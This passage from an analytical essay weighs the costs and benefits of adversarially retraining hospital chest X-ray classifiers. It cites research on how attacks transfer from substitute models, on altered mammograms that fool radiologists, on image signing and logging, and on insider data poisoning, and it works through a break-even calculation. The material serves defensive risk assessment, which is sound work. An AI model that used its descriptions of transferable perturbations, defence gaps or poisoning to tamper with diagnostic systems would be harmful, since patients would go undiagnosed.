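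These motives don't fit the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier well. A hospital uses it to help its own radiologists, and nobody earns more when it misses a collapsed lung. An attacker would have to want to hurt patients, extort money or discredit the hospital. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson considered such attacks unlikely. He noted that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few seemed motivated to do it. He also called adversarial attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He considered attacks on imaging not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals.

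Whether to act early is a separate question. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues borrow the "procrastination principle" from the history of the internet, whose designers often waited for problems to arise before solving them. Acting early could make medical AI more resilient before hospitals depend on it, but could also commit them to defences against the wrong attacks. Finlayson and colleagues oppose keeping vulnerable models out of use until they are robust, because patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. They prefer smaller steps, such as recording a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner takes it.

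### What has happened so far

In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) reviewed attacks on models that read eye images and found no description of a real attack anywhere in medicine. Their search covered open-access papers, mostly about eyes, so it could have missed incidents elsewhere. They also invited several companies to join them in testing commercial models, and none agreed. An attack might look like an ordinary AI mistake, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare.

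Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He believes these attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but nobody can check this without data.

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), published on its website, claims that someone attacked a model by adding a universal perturbation to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust over six weeks. This shouldn't count as a recorded incident, because the report names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no official source appears to confirm it. Its details are also hard to reconcile. The perturbation supposedly produced confident negative results, yet the vendor noticed it when scores drifted towards the middle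 of the range.

Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files until it pays, is a proven threat. According to Healthcare in Europe, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. The Record reports that hospitals postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures after an attack on Synnovis, a British pathology provider. Adversarial training would not have prevented any of this, because the attackers did not need to fool a model.

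### What an attacker would need

An attacker needs a way to change the image before the model reads it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers. An intruder who can view these images can't necessarily alter them, but criminals do get deep into hospital networks. In 2021, ransomware entered the Irish health service through a phishing email and spread unnoticed for several weeks, according to a radiology fellow quoted by Healthcare in Europe.

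AI could make such break-ins easier. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* quotes a speaker at a 2026 radiology congress who said that anyone with an internet connection can now attempt what once took advanced programming skills. The speaker was describing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. That doesn't work on the hypothetical classifier, because it takes no written instructions. AI that finds flaws in hospital software would be more relevant, and it might also write the code to alter scans. But criminals already break into hospitals without AI and make money by encrypting files. Easier access would matter most if they also found a way to profit from changing diagnoses.

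The attacker also needs the model's weights or a good substitute. Bortsova and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from a substitute to a target that the attacker can't query. Their models detected diabetic eye disease, chest diseases and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Some were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the target's AUROC.

| Target and substitute | Eye disease | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
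|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same data and architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, same data, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target not pretrained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same data and architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained, different data, same architecture | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
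| Neither pretrained, different data and architecture | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pretraining made attacks transfer much better for eye disease and chest X-rays, the two tasks where it also improved accuracy most. Bortsova and colleagues think pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, so their decision boundaries lie closer together. On lymph nodes, where pretraining didn't improve accuracy, it made attacks transfer less well.

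A manufacturer with private training data and an unusual network therefore has some protection. For chest X-rays, the least informed attacker in the table reduced AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.65. That attack used perturbations of about 2.5/255, already faintly visible on X-rays, while Ma and colleagues needed only 1/255 when they had the model's weights. But private data alone may not be enough. In another experiment, a pretrained eye-disease model was trained further on a small dataset, and the attacker trained a substitute with the same architecture on different images. The attack still cut AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13.

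Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers publish less about a model's design and rely less on standard components, as long as accuracy doesn't drop much. They advise defending a model when its users have a reason to manipulate the result and can change the input without being detected. The insurer's mole classifier meets both conditions more clearly than the hospital's X-ray product does.

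### Would a radiologist notice?

A small perturbation to a scan leaves the disease visible to a person. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a specialist may catch such an attack easily, because the AI's answer doesn't match the image. This protection depends on the doctor examining the scan properly. It is weaker if the hospital uses the AI to decide which scans to read first, because a patient the AI wrongly clears may wait longer for a doctor to read their scan.

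Their experiment tested a harder case, in which the attacker changes the anatomy. They trained a generative network to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. Of the 363 images their diagnostic model had classified correctly, it got 251 (69.1%) wrong after they were altered. Removing cancer changed the model's answer on 42 of 44 images.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mix of real and altered mammograms and identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. One recognised every real image but only 35% of the fakes. The researchers next showed them 100 real images beside their altered versions. Two specialists improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse, falling from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also mistook more real mammograms for fakes.

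A 2026 study of fully synthetic X-rays gave similar results. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that 41% of 17 radiologists noticed the AI-generated images without being warned. Once they knew to look, their average accuracy rose to 75%. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* adds that years of experience made no difference.

Adversarial training wouldn't help with either kind of fake. If someone removes a tumour from a mammogram, a perfectly robust model should report that the altered image shows no cancer, but the hospital needs to know that the image has changed.

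### Controls that leave the model alone

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel changes the code. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing the hash when the image is captured and comparing it with the hash of the image that reaches the model. A digital signature also uses a secret key, so an intruder who alters the image can't create a valid new signature. The hospital has to check the signature before any program compresses or resizes the image, since those ordinary changes would also invalidate it.

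Signing does not detect changes made inside the scanner before the image is signed. A fraudster who photographs a mole at a misleading angle would get a valid signature. Someone who controls the computer running the AI could also alter the image after the signature is checked.

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, which limits each account to what it needs | Accounts with no right to change images | Insiders with that right, and thieves who steal their passwords |
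| Network separation | Malware spreading from an office computer to the scanners | Intruders already in the imaging network, or an infected disc loaded there |
| Signed images | Any change between signing and checking | Changes inside the scanner, or after the check |
| Logging | Long attacks, by showing who changed which image | The first altered scans, and changes that the system doesn't record |
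| Independent reading by a doctor | Small perturbations that leave the disease visible | Convincing changes to anatomy |
| Adversarial training | Many small perturbations, wherever the attacker adds them | Large changes, altered anatomy and ransomware |

Access control and network separation also protect against ransomware, so a hospital has reason to pay for them even if nobody attacks its AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, recommends limited permissions and logging for clinical AI. Controls outside the model don't lower its accuracy. Signing every image may be harder to set up, because older scanners might not support it.

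Insiders remain difficult to stop. They may also carry out a different attack by corrupting the images that a model learns from. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who slips 250 altered images into a training set of a million. Signatures would not expose the altered images if the insider could sign them, and ordinary adversarial training isn't designed to prevent this kind of attack.

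### A break-even test

Retraining is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost plus any harm from lost accuracy:

$$p\,N\,M_a\,V > C + M_c\,V$$

Here p is the yearly chance that a given hospital suffers an attack, and N is the number of hospitals. M_a is the number of missed diagnoses that retraining prevents per attack, and M_c is the number that lost accuracy causes each year across all the hospitals. V is the cost of one missed diagnosis, and C is the yearly cost of retraining. Nobody knows most of these values, so the following assumptions are invented:

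- The vendor has 100 hospitals, each reading 300 chest X-rays a day, and 5% of the X-rays show disease.
- An attack hides the disease from the AI on every X-ray at one hospital for 30 days. The old model finds none of these patients and the retrained one finds 70%.
- Radiologists catch 80% of the patients whom the AI misses.
- A missed diagnosis costs $20,000.
- The vendor retrains once a year. It pays $6,750 for computation, $35,000 for labels, $26,000 for FDA review and $5,000 per hospital for installation, or about $568,000 in total.

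An attack would affect 450 patients with the disease. The retrained model would find 315 of them, but radiologists would have caught 252 of those anyway. Retraining would therefore prevent 63 missed diagnoses per attack, a benefit worth $1.26 million. Across the 100 hospitals, about 547,500 patients a year have the disease, so even a small loss of sensitivity affects many people.

| Loss of sensitivity on ordinary X-rays | Extra missed diagnoses per year | Yearly chance of attack per hospital needed to break even |
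|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.45% |
| 0.1 points | 110 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 points | 548 | 9.1% |
| 2 points | 2,190 | 35% |

The result depends mainly on how much accuracy retraining loses. Doubling the computation would raise the break-even chance in the first row only from 0.451% to 0.456%. If accuracy fell by half a point, free retraining would still need attacks on almost nine of the 100 hospitals every year to break even. The assumed cost of a missed diagnosis hardly matters in that case, because it applies both to the harm from lost accuracy and to the harm from attacks. The length of the attack matters more. If staff noticed after three days, every percentage in the last column would be ten times as high, and the one in the last row would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

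If the 460 ransomware attacks the FBI counted in 2025 had each hit a different hospital, they would have affected about 8% of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States. Even if retraining didn't make the AI less accurate, it would break even only if about one in 17 of those attackers also altered scans for a month. If AI doubled the number of break-ins, one in 34 would be enough. The FBI may not hear of every attack, but attackers would still need a reason to alter scans.

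Other controls also raise the attack rate needed to justify retraining. If signing images stopped nine in ten attacks, the rate before signing would have to be ten times as high, or 4.5% if retraining caused no loss of accuracy.

The vendor can't measure the loss from retraining precisely enough to settle the question. Testing for a two-point loss took 1,180 diseased patients. Under the same assumptions, ruling out a half-point loss would take about 18,800, and ruling out a tenth-of-a-point loss would take 471,000, which is most of the diseased patients that all 100 hospitals see in a year.

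Adversarial training is much easier to justify for a new product, which needs labels, review and installation anyway. It adds about $6,000 of computation to the tuning programme, plus the cost of testing robustness. If it didn't reduce accuracy, one attack in 210 years across the 100 hospitals would be enough to justify the extra computation. Losing half a point of accuracy would still outweigh this advantage.

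### Does robustness help on ordinary scans?

The cost of adversarial training would be easier to justify if it also helped a model cope with different scanners, because the manufacturer would benefit even if nobody attacked its product. Finlayson's FAQ gives a reason to expect this. Adversarial examples show how badly a model can perform on data unlike its training images, so a model that resists them might rely more on real signs of disease.

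The best evidence for adversarial retraining comes from Mouton and colleagues, who found that it improved performance on most artificially damaged images. Real images from other hospitals are a better test, and on those, neither Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tumour models nor Han and colleagues' best chest X-ray model showed an overall gain.

Another reason for doubt is that a scanner can change an image by far more than the perturbation budget. If one scanner's images have 5% more contrast, a pixel 100 grey levels brighter than mid-grey becomes another five levels brighter, which is five times the change that a budget of 1/255 allows. Adversarial training at that budget doesn't prepare the model for such a change, which may be why the X-ray models of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues remained sensitive to contrast.

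A modest improvement on unfamiliar scanners could outweigh a small loss on familiar ones. Suppose the retrained model's detection rate were 0.5 percentage points lower on familiar scanners but three points higher on unfamiliar ones. It would find more patients overall if unfamiliar scanners produced more than about 14% of the X-rays. But the manufacturer could also train an ordinary model on images with varied contrast, blur and noise, which takes little more computation than ordinary training. If that model did equally well on unfamiliar scanners, the manufacturer would have no reason to pay for adversarial training to handle scanner variation.
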